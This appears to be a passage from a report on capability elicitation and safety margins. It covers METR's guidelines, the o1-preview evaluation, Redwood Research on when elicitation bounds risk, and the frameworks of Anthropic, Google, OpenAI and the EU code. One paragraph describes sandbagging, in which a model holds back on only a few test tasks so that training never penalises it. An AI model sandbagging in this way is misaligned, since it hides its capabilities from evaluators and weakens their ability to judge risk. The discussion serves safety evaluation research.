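Suppose out of 100 test runs, 40 succeed, 25 have spurious failures and 35 have real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 65%. If the evaluator instead fixes the problems and repeats those 25 runs, and 15 succeed, the score is 55%. Both methods follow the guidelines, so evaluators should report which one they used.

Sorting failures into spurious and real ones is the weak point. A bad habit should count as spurious only if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty using information from earlier in a long conversation, but on ARC-AGI-3, much of what looked like this difficulty disappeared when the scaffold preserved the model's reasoning. An evaluator who blamed the model rather than the scaffold would have called the failure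 real and greatly underestimated what the model could do.

When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the categories behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the testers know. At the end of an evaluation, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, and someone compares the projection with what the model can do by then. This comparison would be especially valuable for a capped model because it would gradually show whether past margins had been too small.

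METR's 2024 evaluation of o1-preview shows how an evaluation can end without finding an upper limit on a model's capability. According to OpenAI's system card, METR had an early version for two weeks and a later one for six days. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among several options at each step, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

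METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, even though the model scored no higher than a public model. A small amount of work had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of them reflected fundamental limits. When a score is still rising at the end of an evaluation, the trend is more informative than the final score.

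The weights can also change between the evaluation and the release. With 12 attempts per task, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of OpenAI's high-school-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional-level challenges, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI still judged the final model to be below its medium-risk threshold for cybersecurity. But a margin based on the earlier version would have needed to cover this increase in addition to any later improvements made outside the company.

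### Weights that a developer controls and weights that have spread

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how an evaluation can set an upper limit on what attackers could do with a model. A red team is a group of testers who play the part of the attackers. If the testers are more numerous and more skilled than the attackers, and can use the same published methods, the attackers are unlikely to get more out of the model than the testers did. One hundred full-time contractors might be a good substitute for the lone terrorists who could plausibly try to misuse a model, but no red team can stand in for everyone who will ever do research on it.

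Later gains in capability matter little while the weights are secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, then add safeguards or withdraw the model if it has become too capable. If the weights are public or stolen, later tests may reveal a danger, but nobody can retrieve the copies. The decision to release the weights therefore has to rest on a forecast of everything people will learn to do with the model.

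The illustration above gives an idea of how much this changes the necessary margin. Let h be the measured time horizon, T the horizon at which the model would become dangerous, and G the factor by which the horizon could grow before the developer can respond. The model is safe by this measure if:

h × G < T

Suppose T is 40 hours, the next test is six months away, and responding takes another two months. Eight months of growth at the illustrated rate gives G = 3^(0.6 × 8/12), or about 1.55, so the measured horizon can be as high as 26 hours. If the weights are public and the forecast has to cover five years, G is 27 and the measured horizon must be below 1.5 hours. That limit is still too high, because outsiders with the weights can fine-tune the model as well as run it for longer. A short gap between tests isn't fully safe either, because the formula assumes steady growth and a sudden jump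 like Astra's with the Provider Adapter would use up a small margin.

Repeated tests also work only if the model is trying. Redwood Research is concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks should remove this behaviour if it appears during training, but a model could hold back on only a few tasks. Suppose a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never penalises the sandbagging.

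Fine-tuning works only if people can demonstrate good performance or recognise it. This should be easier for a model capped near human level than for one far above it, since a person can spend a week checking what an agent did in five minutes. But a model with average human ability overall can still be better than people at some tasks, such as identifying an anonymous writer from their style, and testers might not think to test for them.

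### What company frameworks and the EU code require

Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability, and 1% of compute for elicitation. The company dropped both rules in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Testers instead had to match the efforts of likely attackers and informally estimate how further research would affect the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

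That assessment was fair, because the old figures would have been too small in some cases. If a sixfold buffer is read as a factor of training compute, it would not have covered several of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review. DeepSeek used about 5% as many chip-hours to produce R1 as it had used for V3, so a 1% elicitation budget would not have covered that kind of reasoning training either. Still, figures that are too small can be corrected, and outsiders can check them more easily than an informal estimate.

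The same revision required full assessments after six months of accumulated post-training improvements instead of three, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This wording excluded surprises like the recent arrival of reasoning models.

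The current policy, in force since July 2026, requires Anthropic to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Analysis of a new scaffold for an existing public model would therefore normally wait until the next regular report, even if the scaffold made the model much more capable.

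Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a margin into testing by defining alert thresholds that should go off if a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment. Google says it seeks to test with appropriate scaffolds and inference compute, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. If progress makes the margin too small, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It checks for material changes after post-training runs, and a new version needs another full assessment if it is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the case for its safety.

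To assess AI research ability, Google also relies on how much its models speed up its own work, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. That is reasonable for a model its staff use every day, but would be less so for an old model that Google had stopped improving, or one that the whole field was studying because a cap had ruled out anything newer.

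OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company can now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and gives this as a reason for tests that it can run frequently. In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU code. The framework treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability and calls for safety margins. As an example, the company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

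OpenAI applied this principle to Astra before its release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's rule, this uncertainty about the upper limit was enough, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have let the company wait for more evidence.

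Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Further post-training can require an update, as can new ways of using the model that materially increase risk. During a long halt, the first exception would matter a lot. If the weights stay the same and someone outside the company publishes a much better scaffold, OpenAI would have to decide whether the model's capabilities have changed. They would have changed in the sense that matters for risk, and stating this explicitly would strengthen the framework.

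The EU rules are the most explicit about elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for evaluation throughout a model's lifecycle. According to the summary of its testing appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The code's examples include adjusting inference compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

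This standard rises automatically as methods improve, so it suits a capped model better than a fixed list of tests would. But it is vague, because there is no agreed definition of state-of-the-art elicitation, and the best published method for one model may be wrong for another. METR (2025) offers a more definite structure in a template framework for companies based on the code. The template specifies points in development and deployment that trigger lighter or fuller evaluations, and it includes safety margins.

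As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the code is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to comply with binding law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that law's rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply.

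All these arrangements depend on the developer still controlling the model and having a reason to keep testing it. OpenAI's six-monthly decision covers its most capable models, which no longer include its open-weight gpt-oss models, even though outsiders can still improve those.
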